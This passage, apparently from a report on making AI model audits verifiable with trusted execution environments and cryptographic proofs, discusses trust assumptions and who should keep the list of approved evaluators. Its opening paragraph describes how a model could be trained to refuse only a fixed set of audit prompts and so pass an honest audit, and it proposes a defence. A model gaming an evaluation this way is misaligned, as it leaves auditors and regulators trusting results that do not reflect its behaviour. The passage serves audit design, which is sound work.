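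The company in the example uses a fixed set of 1,000 prompts, so its developers could train a candidate to refuse those prompts and little else. The candidate would pass an honest run, even if the run were repeated, carried out in a TEE or proved cryptographically. To prevent this, the company could log the candidate's digest before drawing the prompts from a larger private collection.

Each audit usually reveals its test data to the developer, so the auditor needs fresh data for the next one. A TEE can keep the auditor's prompts hidden so that they can be reused, but only if they were secret to begin with. The three benchmarks used in the Nitro prototype were already public.

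### What a reader still has to trust

With a TEE, a reader has to trust the hardware vendor's keys and firmware, and whoever has physical access to the machine. The public image must also compute its digests correctly.

With a cryptographic proof, the reader no longer relies on the hardware. The reader relies instead on mathematical assumptions, such as the security of hash functions, and on a circuit that expresses the right computation. The software may also contain errors. Solberg notes that FlashProve's protocol has computer-checked security proofs, but that its developers only tested the programs that implement it.

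With either method, someone has to decide which evaluator is approved. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* says that an agency has a conflict of interest if it both runs the evaluation and keeps the list of approved digests, and that it would be better for a regulator or standards body to keep the list. If an engineer had approved variant B's altered scoring function in good faith, both methods would certify the count of 14.
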